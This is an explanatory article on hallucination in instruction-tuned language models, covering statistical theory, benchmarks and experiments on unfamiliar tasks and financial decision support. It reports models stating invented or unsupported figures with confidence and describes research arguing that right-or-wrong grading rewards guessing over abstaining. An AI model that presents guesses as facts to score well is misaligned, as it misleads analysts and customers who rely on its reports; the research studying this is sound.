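# Hallucination in instruction-tuned language models on unfamiliar tasks, and its dangers in financial decision support

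## What hallucination, instruction tuning and unfamiliar tasks are

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their source material. Researchers call this hallucination. Brokers, fund companies and investors now use these models to read company reports and answer financial questions. In *FinGPT*, a study of open models trained on financial tasks, Wang, Yang and Wang (2023) wrote that hallucination occurs "particularly when dealing with unfamiliar or unseen tasks" and called it "especially perilous" in finance.

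The first half of that claim is about when models hallucinate, and the second is about harm. To judge either half, readers need to know how a program that predicts text comes to answer questions, and what "hallucination" and "unfamiliar" mean here, because researchers use both words in several senses.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, explains how the model generates text one token at a time. The model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. It does not look up facts at any step. After "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller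 probabilities to thousands of other tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, have it predict each next token, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ they try to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

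$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the word the author wrote. The formula does not measure truth, which affects training only to the extent that true sentences are more common than false ones in the training text.

Pretraining alone yields a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with three more, since a list of questions is ordinary text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), which argues against testing base models for reasoning, gives the example of textbooks, which often print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model can reproduce that pattern by following the word "Answer" with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong, and this is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

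Instruction tuning turns a model that completes text into one that answers the user. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a desired response, add markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and train the base model further on the result. The loss is the same sum as before, but taken only over the response tokens. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained on roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. Newer systems often use millions, many of them machine-generated.

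Chan and colleagues point out that in the tuning data, the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful response. When someone later asks a question, the software puts the same marker after it, so the most probable continuation is text that looks like a successful response. This matters to Chan and colleagues because it makes it fair to test the model's responses for correctness. It also suggests why the model sounds confident. A successful response to "What was the company's operating cash flow?" usually gives a sum of money. If the tuning pairs seldom show "I don't know" as the desired response, a sum of money remains a probable response even when the model has no sound basis for the figure.

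Post-training is all training after pretraining. Besides instruction tuning, it usually includes preference training, in which people or other models compare responses and developers adjust the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. It often also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use honesty and truthfulness as criteria alongside helpfulness, so post-training can either reduce or encourage hallucination.

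### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the model's input or known facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. ChatGPT offered a mathematical term and DeepSeek a shopping scheme. All three gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

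Researchers do not agree on how to define hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose a strict definition that excludes wrong answers given with a warning that they may be wrong, because the warning gives the reader a reason to check. *GenAI*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has a looser definition that covers anything inaccurate or misleading that the model presents as fact.

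Under a definition that loose, almost any flat misstatement counts. The narrower sense leaves out several errors that have other causes and other cures. Take an invented valve maker with revenue of €400 million and cost of sales of €260 million. A model that copies both figures correctly and then gives the gross margin as 38%, when it is 35%, has made an arithmetic slip: the inputs have a source and the division went wrong. A summary of the annual report that mentions the rise in revenue and leaves out the auditor's doubts about the company's survival contains an omission, though every sentence in it may be true. And if the model projects revenue of €430 million for next year and the company then takes €390 million, that is a bad forecast. No fact existed at the time for the projection to contradict. (A projection that cites an analysts' consensus nobody published is another matter. The consensus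 is a hallucination whatever the revenue turns out to be.)

Outdated answers are harder to classify. Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, found that GPT-4 gave PERF as the stock symbol of Perfumania Holdings, although the company had delisted, and they treat this as part of the hallucination problem. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would exclude such answers because it defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with the input. By that definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even after Paris has held the next one. The distinction is useful in finance because facts go out of date quickly, and newer data fixes an outdated answer but not necessarily an invented one. However, many tests score both as wrong, so their error rates mix the two.

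### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

An unfamiliar task is an instruction or answer format unlike those in the model's tuning data. For example, a model tuned to label headlines as good or bad news faces an unfamiliar task when it has to sort loan conditions by who may waive them. An unfamiliar fact is one that the model did not reliably learn in pretraining, such as the valve maker's 2011 dividend. Evidence is missing when the document the user supplied does not contain the answer to the question.

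These can easily occur separately. "What dividend did the company pay in 2011?" is an ordinary question, and the only difficulty is knowing the fact. Evidence can also be missing from a question in a format that models handle every day. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took exam-style finance questions and removed conditions that the answer depends on. One original question stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The altered version omitted the size of the fall and asked for it, offering four choices. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and put its confidence at 85, although nothing in the question determined the answer.

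One wrong answer doesn't show that a fact is unfamiliar to a model, because the model may answer correctly when the question is worded differently. Kim and colleagues test for this by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. About ten rephrasings give fairly stable labels. Further rephrasings can only change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of questions whose answers the model cannot access.

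Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, write that queries beyond the pretraining data tend to produce plausible falsehoods, while queries unlike the tuning data tend to produce nonsense. They use "unfamiliar" only for the first kind, meaning queries that resemble the tuning data in style but need concepts the base model lacks. Their experiments, which vary the tuning data, cover only this kind. They mention nonsense when describing the problem but do not test that claim.

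If the remark is right, it is hard to reconcile with a claim about "unseen tasks". A model on an unseen task would mostly fail visibly, by giving a label that is not on the list or a paragraph where the user wanted one word. The plausible inventions that worry a bank would come from unfamiliar facts and missing evidence, which occur even in tasks the model has practised thousands of times. But the remark may be too simple for current models. Tuning data now covers so many formats that a new task may resemble several old ones closely enough for the model to give a fluent answer in roughly the right form. That answer can be plausible but false. Either way, an experiment with obscure trivia is weak evidence about unseen tasks, and vice versa.

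Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the details of their training data private, as Barolo notes, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a given task is unfamiliar to their models. The common label "zero-shot" does not help much, because it means only that the prompt contains no worked examples of the task. The model may still have been trained extensively on that task during tuning. *FinGPT* uses the term more strictly, to mean that the model also had no training on the task.

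### An analyst asks for operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in over a period. Companies report it in their cash flow statement. Suppose an analyst gives a model one page of the valve maker's annual report, the income statement. It shows revenue, cost of sales, depreciation of €21 million and net profit of €38 million. The analyst asks for the operating cash flow, which is not on that page.

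- An abstention: "The extract does not give operating cash flow. The cash flow statement should have it."
- A hallucination: "Operating cash flow was €64 million, up from €57 million a year earlier."
- A grounded answer, possible only once the analyst adds the cash flow statement: "€47 million, from the line for net cash from operating activities."

A statement is grounded if a reader can trace it to the supplied source, whether or not it is true. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model has to answer according to that document and replies "Paris", its answer is true but ungrounded.

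Some cases are harder to classify than the invented €64 million. A model might add depreciation back to net profit and report €59 million. This common shortcut ignores the €12 million that the valve maker tied up in extra stock, a figure that is not on the page. The €59 million would be defensible as an estimate if the model stated its method and gaps, but it has no support as the company's reported cash flow. Or the model might answer "€38 million", presenting a number that is on the page as the figure the analyst asked for.

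Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, observed this last error with questions about Indian mutual funds. GPT-4.1 was asked for a fund category's net inflow and given a record in which a field named "growth" held the month's change in assets. It reported that change, Rs. 84,955 crore, as the net inflow, which was actually Rs. 29,329 crore. Three models were wrong in 96 of 126 answers to questions of this sort, compared with 7 of 126 when they received every candidate figure clearly labelled. The models were prompted to use any data provided, which must have pushed them towards an answer, and Yadav and colleagues present the counts as showing how the failure arises, not how often. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and mostly flagged the gap or responded with a question.

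Because the number is real and traceable, they do not call this hallucination. But no line of the record gives that amount as a net inflow, so the statement is a hallucination if the term is defined to include any unsupported statement.

### Abstentions, confidence and rates

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or not in the source. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing whenever it is not certain, though it would then be nearly useless. A hallucination rate, the share of outputs that are unfounded, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the total includes abstentions. When Kang and Liu asked GPT-4 to match stock symbols to companies, it abstained on 42.3% of the questions and was right on 90.4% of the rest. It was wrong on 9.6% of the questions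 it answered, or about 5.5% of all the questions, and right on only about 52% of all the questions.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, 80% of them are correct. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the supplied text cannot support an answer. Claude-4-Sonnet was the best-calibrated model in the test, but only 68.5% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right. Even good calibration would not be enough for an analyst. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the analyst pick out the wrong answers.

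### The work that finance asks of these models

Financial decision support includes reading and summarising company filings, computing ratios, classifying news and advising customers. FINRA reports that the most common use among its member firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them. Much of this work involves giving the model a document, often through retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval can supply a fact that is unfamiliar to the model, but if it fetches the wrong page, the model lacks the evidence it needs, as in the example of the analyst's income statement.

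Classifying news is closer to the tasks in *FinGPT*, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels and has little room to invent anything. A model advising customers has far more room to invent, and the information it lacks is often a fact about the customer. Yadav and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund has returned. Over the same three years, one version of the fund returned 14.72% a year and another, with higher fees, returned 13.97%, and the model can't tell from the question which one the customer holds.

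## Statistical theory: why a trained model guesses

Pretraining does not measure truth. Two mathematical results explain why a base model would produce some false statements even if its training text contained no errors.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. An inequality such as 17 < 252,395 is instead systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and that the model writes without a prompt.

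One more document drawn from the same source as the training data might state a fact that the training data doesn't contain. The probability of this is called the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but the share of training statements whose fact appears only once gives a good estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one statement is removed from the training data, its fact is absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. This share therefore measures how often a statement is new relative to the other training data, and a statement in the next document is in nearly the same position.

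A model that generates statements is calibrated if, among all the statements it produces with a given probability, the average frequency in the source equals that probability. So if 20% of the source's statements are not in the training data, a calibrated model produces statements outside that data about 20% of the time. But the training data gives no evidence about which of these unseen statements are true, and for most kinds of fact the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost everything the model produces outside the training data is false.

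For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%, the result is:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, the number of training statements. Mis is the model's distance from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. $|F|$ is the number of true statements of this kind, and $|H|$ is the number of plausible false ones.

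Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone does not imply a much higher minimum hallucination rate. They construct an almost perfectly calibrated model that mostly repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its hallucination rate is no higher than the once-seen share.

### A figure in a single filing

Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 million statements of company figures, and 20 million of them give a figure that appears nowhere else, so the once-seen share is 20%. Newspapers, brokers and data sites repeat a large company's revenue hundreds of times, while the valve maker's operating cash flow of €47 million appears in only one filing. If every figure has 100,000 plausible wrong values, the third term of the formula is 0.003 and the fourth is 0.0007. A perfectly calibrated base model that writes statements of this kind would invent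 at least 19.6% of them.

The 20 million figures that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many other figures, such as the valve maker's 2011 dividend, are missing from it. The model may still get the once-seen figures right, including the €47 million, because they were in its training data.

Kalai and Vempala prove a separate minimum hallucination rate for each kind of fact. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that the training data repeats. These include the titles of books and articles, which early chatbots were notorious for inventing. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles. By the same reasoning, something else must explain why a model invents the revenue of a famous company.

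Company figures only partly fit the proof's assumptions. The proof requires that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. But this year's revenue is usually close to last year's, and a gross margin can be calculated from two other figures. A model can learn such patterns and guess closer to the truth, though it would still usually miss the exact figure.

### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

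In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a broader result by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid statements.

Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates something in $\mathcal{E}$. For the judging test, half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model serves as the judge: it accepts a statement as valid if $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The share of items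 it misjudges is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is a mild measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains those same statements.

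The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So the model produces each accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge wrongly rejects valid statements that fall below the threshold. Half the test items are valid, so the share of training text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's output below the threshold is the same to within $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of the statements below the threshold are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so these valid statements make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output. The rest of its below-threshold output is error. Adding the bounds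 for the two cases gives the inequality.

The valve maker's 2011 dividend shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the dividend was between 1 and 100 cents a share, and a model that has never seen it gives each amount a probability of 1/100. There are 99 errors, so the threshold is 1/99. Every amount falls below it, so $\delta$ is 0 and the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The judge is correct on the half of the test made up of errors and wrong on the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/99, or 98.99%, and the true rate is 99%. If the model has learned the dividend and gives it all the probability, the judge makes no mistakes and the bound is negative.

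Kalai and colleagues also explain why $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If the probabilities of all above-threshold statements are multiplied by a common factor and the total is rescaled to 1, the size of $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss at a factor of 1. If that slope is not zero, a small adjustment to the factor would lower the loss, and training would normally make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

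The 2025 result covers both prompts and training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". It also fixes a weakness in the 2023 formula. A birthday has only 364 possible wrong dates, so that formula's third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which more than cancels a once-seen share of 20%. The corresponding term in the 2025 version is 2/364, about 0.005.

The theory also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that determines the answer comes earlier in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model removes this kind of error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before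 answering, spelled out the word and counted one. Such improvements would not enable a model to supply a dividend that the training text never mentioned.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Developers could use post-training to teach a base model to abstain when it would otherwise make up an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining, because most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a figure right, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance of being right is only 1%.

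A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let $t$ be the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With confidence $c$, the expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) The model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and does better to abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 and should answer.

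Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

In the 2026 *Nature* version of the work, Kalai and colleagues give an example of the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes many fewer errors.

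Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. To test the idea, they had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty they tried.

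Without the precaution, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

The argument about grading is weaker as an account of causes. In its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, methods and model versions partly by test scores. That is plausible, but neither version of the paper compares models whose developers used different grading rules. Training experiments that vary the reward are better evidence.

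### Abstaining means giving up calibration

Neither theorem makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." The theorem implies that such a program cannot be calibrated, and they write in the *Nature* version that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

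That result sounds alarming only because "calibration" has two meanings. An analyst wants a model whose stated confidence can be trusted, whereas the theorems compare how often the model generates a statement with how often the training text contains it. A model that answers only when it can do so correctly, and otherwise says "I don't know", can be perfectly calibrated in the analyst's sense. But it is a bad predictor by the standard of pretraining, because it produces "I don't know" far more often than the training text does and never produces the unseen figures that make up a fifth of the source.

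Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of the 2023 assumptions but look at a simpler property, the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that produces such statements hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the 2023 paper's weaker set of assumptions, the bound became trivial once the training data grew large enough, so more data might still have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava show that more data would not solve it as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

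The framework, though, counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it. If the source is Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even a correctly computed gross margin. The result is convincing for arbitrary facts, where a new statement is nearly always made up, but it does not show that a model must fail when it derives new figures from known ones.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by experiment. They trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. When every record appeared only once,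 a calibrated model's output would have been close to 100% false, so these models were far from calibrated at that point. They also fine-tuned larger language models on biographies, and these too hallucinated more when more of the facts appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The result supports the trade-off in the theory and counts against the common practice of removing every duplicate from training data. However, the film models are very different from a modern assistant. Because they see only one item at a time, they can splice two real records into a false one, and Miao and Kearns note that models that see more items at a time hallucinate less. Some of the errors therefore come from a poor model rather than missing facts.

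### Facts or tasks

Wang and colleagues' claim in *FinGPT* is about unfamiliar tasks, which the theory covers much less well. The 2023 proof does not include prompts. In an appendix, Kalai and Vempala observe that prompts unlike the training data can cause far more hallucination, such as one asking for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami. This observation concerns the worst case and includes no rate. The 2025 theorem includes prompts but assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training dialogues. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. They list unusual prompts among several other causes of error but prove no theorem about them.

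One part of the paper does fit labelling tasks like those in *FinGPT*. If each question has exactly one correct answer among $C$ options and abstention is not allowed, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest misjudgement rate that any setting of the model's parameters could reach. With three labels for news (good, bad and neutral) and an opt of 15%, the model must mislabel at least 20% of headlines. But opt describes only the best possible version of the model. A large model may be able to sort loan conditions accurately by who may waive them and still do it badly because nothing in its tuning data resembled the task. In that case opt is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate given by the formula, however many mistakes the model makes.

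The once-seen argument is therefore a good reason to think that models hallucinate on unfamiliar facts. For unfamiliar tasks, the theory gives reasons to expect errors but does not show that those errors would be plausible made-up answers.

### Errors on facts the model knows

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test called TrapQA to separate missing facts from facts that a model has but fails to use. They paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, plus one detail that ruled one of them out. The tested models had to choose between the two names in 2,925 such questions, without web search.

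Each question came in two versions, one with only the names and one with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about the decisive detail for each scientist. A model that answered both separate questions correctly had the knowledge it needed.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
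|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

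In every row, the model knew both facts in more than a third of its errors and lacked both in at most 5.5%. Knowing both facts still helped. Claude at low thinking was wrong on 19% of the questions where it knew both facts and on 40% of the others. Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

A second set of 500 questions included the decisive information in the prompt. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model on 36.4%.

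Hu and colleagues explain both results by frequency. They argue that pretraining text links short distances with walking so often that this association outweighs the detail that should decide the question. Their mathematical derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two competing associations, which is most of what they want to prove. They could not inspect the models' training data to count the associations. In one indirect check, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea. They suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, and not from fame in general.

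The experiment is good evidence that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but weaker evidence about why. It also does not test the behaviour that the two theorems describe. Every question offered only two options, so the models could not invent a third scientist, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether they would abstain.

### Systems with documents and tools

Both theorems give a floor for a base model, but banks and brokers use models that have been through post-training, often with retrieval, a calculator and instructions to cite sources. Post-training can increase miscalibration by any amount, which lowers the floor because miscalibration is subtracted from it. Outsiders cannot calculate the floor for the underlying base model either, because the once-seen share depends on training data that companies keep private. The theorems therefore give no reason to doubt a vendor's report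 that its assistant invents 2% of figures.

The theorems imply that neither cleaning the training text nor adding examples of "I don't know" to it will make a base model reliable on rare figures. They don't predict how large the errors will be, because they count an error of €1 million the same as one of €100 million.

The statistical pressure to guess largely disappears when the prompt contains the document with the answer. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that a model must contradict or embellish a source in its prompt, because software could compare the output with the source and discard whatever does not match. Models do make such mistakes, as the mutual fund answers and the car wash question show, but how often they do so has to be measured.

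Suppose that retrieval finds the right page for 95 of an analyst's 100 questions. For the other five, the model lacks the information it needs, as with the unseen dividend, and must either guess or abstain. Guessing every time would make nearly all five answers wrong, whereas abstaining every time would avoid these errors. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorems. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing here too, because abstaining after a failed search still scores zero.

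## Experiments with tasks and instructions the model was not trained on

The statistical theory barely covers unfamiliar tasks, so the first half of Wang and colleagues' claim depends on experiments. The direct method is to tune a model on some tasks and test it on others. This requires knowing all the tuning data, so most such studies used small open models between 2022 and 2024. They usually recorded whether answers were right, but not how many of the wrong ones were plausible inventions.

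### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, collected 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and examples. They tuned Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. The test tasks came from 12 categories absent from training, such as writing titles and completing word analogies.

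Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. T5 scored 30.2 before tuning and 62.0 after tuning on other tasks. A version trained on the test tasks themselves scored 74.3. Tuning on other tasks closed about 70% of the gap between the untuned model and this version, and the remaining 12 points are a rough estimate of how much the score drops when a model has not trained on the task. The prompts included two worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. Scores kept rising as the number of training tasks grew, but using more than 64 examples of each task brought no further gain.

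A higher score does not show that the model understood the new task. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a smaller T5 on the same collection, but cut the definition of each classification task to its list of possible labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. The model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained on the full definitions.

On classification tasks, training on a single example per task raised the share of the model's answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, and the share that were correct from 13% to 43%. Guessing at random among the valid labels gets 42.6% right, so on average the lightly tuned model had learned which answers were allowed but little about how to choose between them. Training on 200 examples per task raised accuracy to 52%, so further training did teach the model something about the tasks.

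The result may not hold for stronger models, since Kung and Peng tested none above 7 billion parameters. Even in that range, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had tuned on varied instructions, lost almost 10 points on open-ended tasks when the test prompts omitted the definitions.

### New wordings and more varied instructions

Instruction-tuned models can lose accuracy when an instruction is worded in a new way, even if the task is familiar. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students write 319 instructions for tasks in two large benchmarks. They then compared the accuracy of five models on these instructions and on instructions the models had seen in tuning. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new wordings.

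Some drops were much larger. Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories, and T0++, another tuned version of T5, fell from 66.1% to 54.7% on yes-or-no tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, no model lost more than 2.2 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the losses on MMLU were small because the students' instructions for exams closely resembled the ones in the tuning data.

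In a further test on seven datasets, they gave Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model also tuned from T5, an instruction for the wrong task. If the model had seen that instruction in tuning, and the instruction called for the same form of answer as the correct task, the model did better on average than with a correct instruction it had not seen. This fits Kung and Peng's finding, since a familiar instruction can prompt an answer in the right form even when it describes the wrong task.

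In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied how many different instructions a model must be trained on before it can follow new ones. Real instructions are hard to count and compare, so they used an artificial task. Each input gives a rule and a string. For the rule "replace *ab* with *x*" and the string *cabd*, the correct output is *cxd*. They trained small models on a million examples and varied the number of rules those examples covered.

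Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply a new one, even with only a few examples of each rule, while models trained on fewer than 300 never did. The kind of rule also mattered. Models trained only on highly repetitive strings scored zero on less repetitive ones, but models trained on a mixture of three kinds of pattern generalised.

In another version of the task, the model had to return the string unchanged when a rule did not apply. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged. This answer has the right form and is correct when the rule does not apply, but the models gave it regardless of the rule. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on a harder task that combined replacing a word with encrypting it. Models can also fall back on a default answer in ordinary language tasks, although the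 threshold of several hundred rules has no obvious equivalent there.

Later work also supports varied training. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on five types of constraint, such as length and keywords, also improved a model's compliance with most other types. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares full tuning sets with smaller selections of high-quality examples. The selections helped on tests of knowledge, but the full sets were better for following instructions. The paper attributes this to broader coverage, although the full sets were also larger.

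### What has changed in newer models

Developers keep their tuning data private, so researchers who test current models have to devise instructions that developers are unlikely to have used. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, a popular test with 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of constraint, including one that requires a response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

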